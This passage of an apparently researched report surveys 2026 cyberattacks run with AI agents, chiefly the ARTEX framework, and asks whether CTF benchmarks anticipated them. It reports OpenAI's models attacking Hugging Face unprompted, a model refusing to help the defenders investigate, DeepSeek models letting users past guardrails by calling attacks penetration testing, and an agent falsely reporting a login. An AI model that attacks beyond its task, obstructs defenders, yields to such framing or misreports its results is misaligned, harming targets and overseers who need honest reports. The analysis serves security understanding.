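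Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that by spring, several criminal groups were using Claude Code in campaigns that lasted weeks. Trend Micro describes two apparently separate groups, one Spanish-speaking and one Portuguese-speaking, whose agents wrote new hacking tools during their attacks. Security software that looks for known tools is less likely to detect new ones.

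In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, taking roughly 17,600 actions (PentesterLab, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a leading US model, which refused to help. The company then used GLM-5.2, which Tenzai also used. Safeguards meant to stop attackers can slow down the people responding to an attack.

The largest wave followed the release of ARTEX on GitHub that same month. ARTEX is an open-source scaffold for penetration testing that works with many models. Its developer withdrew it in October because attackers were using it, but copies still circulate. The security company CrowdStrike found that the Chinese-linked group Vapor Panda had used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, as Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports. Targets included foreign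 ministries, defence companies and telecom providers. The agents mostly ran on DeepSeek, and a person gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while Vapor Panda's agents sometimes exceeded 1,500. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That is 14 times the 100 million that AISI allowed for a whole attempt at The Last Ones, though the two counts may treat repeated text differently.

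Agents can also take over partway through an attack. Kaspersky investigated a campaign against educational institutions in which people broke in by hand, explored for about a day and went quiet for two weeks. They then installed an agent, which took three to four days to get control of the network's administrator accounts.

A cyberattack in November 2026 led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take its online services down. Prime Minister Andy Burnham confirmed that the attack used AI but didn't say whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. A fast automated attack without a language model might look similar, so the public evidence for AI's role is thin. Canada made a similar claim about a breach of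 its export-permit system, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026).

US officials think that hackers linked to China were probably behind breaches of FBI and CIA systems and that they used ARTEX. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that the extent of the breaches is unclear.

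Investigators broadly agree that the methods in these attacks were old. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but says they exploit familiar weaknesses, with greater speed and persistence and at lower cost. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers agrees in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, and thinks organisations with good round-the-clock monitoring can still detect such attacks.

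A Google researcher quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* says there is no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. That may be true of criminals and spies, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network without human help, so attackers may still be involved because of the models they use, or because they prefer to stay in control.

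### Did CTF scores anticipate these results?

Lin and colleagues also ran ARTEMIS on Cybench, which allows the most direct comparison. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 48.6% and CyAgent scored 45.9%, a difference of one challenge out of 37. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS gives a model no new security knowledge but helps it plan and keep track of a long job, which short challenges hardly require. CyAgent also did slightly better on the live network with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5, although Sonnet 4 had the lower Cybench score (35%). Each was run only once on the live network, so that reversal could be due to chance.

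The bug bounty results are mixed. Tenzai claimed a place in the top 1% on several hacking platforms in March 2026 and led HackerOne's ranking within months, so its good results on puzzles came before its good results on live systems. FireCompass says its agents had already scored 100% on the benchmarks it tried, yet programmes accepted only about one in eight of their reports. Nobody could have predicted from those benchmarks that other people would already have reported many of the flaws, or how many reports a company would reject.

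For criminal attacks, a model's price and how often it refuses requests may matter more than having the best CTF score. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI found ARTEX users mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and fairly cheap and showed no apparent guardrails when users described the work as penetration testing. Other models would have ranked higher by CTF score.

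CTFs can also make agents look less dangerous than they are. Lin and colleagues point out that attackers were already using leading models successfully when those models scored around 50% or less on Cybench and similar tests. The conclusion by He and colleagues that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world capability can still be right, because a CTF score may overstate an agent's chance of breaking into one particular company without measuring how many companies an attacker can try. An agent that gets into only one system in 20 will fail against most targets, but an attacker who uses it on 200 systems can expect about ten successes.

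Scores rose quickly through 2025 and 2026, as did the number of documented attacks, so the broad trend in scores was a warning. But nobody could tell from the scores when attackers would adopt agents, which models they would choose, or how many organisations had left a management page open with a weak password.

### What selective reporting hides

Even for a single campaign, published counts can differ by a factor of more than ten.

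| Campaign | Larger count | Smaller count |
|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | About 140 organisations with confirmed or probable break-ins | 9 where CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did afterwards |
| ConnectWise, a cloud backup service | More than 2,250 customer environments with attempted sign-ins | At least 162 compromised |

Nine break-ins among 200 targets would be a success rate of 4.5%, and 140 would be 70%. The lower count comes from the security company Huntress, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). For the second campaign, Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attackers gained access to the 2,250 environments, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) says that the figure refers to attempts.

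Researchers learn most about careless attackers. Cisco Talos collected its evidence from logs that AI coding tools leave on a computer, which a more careful attacker would delete. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware are also harder to observe. The real number of attacks is therefore probably higher than the number publicly reported.

The success rate per attempt is probably lower than published reports suggest, because failures seldom make the news. A security company also has reason to publicise attacks that its products could stop. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over, but some of that increase could come from investigators learning what to look for.

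Decoy systems avoid part of this problem because they record attempts whether or not they succeed. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that from October 3 to November 5, 2026, Amazon's decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents that included the agents' notes on their campaigns. The notes listed successes against other systems, but Amazon couldn't verify them. An agent's account of what it has broken into may be wrong, as when ARTEMIS falsely reported a successful login.
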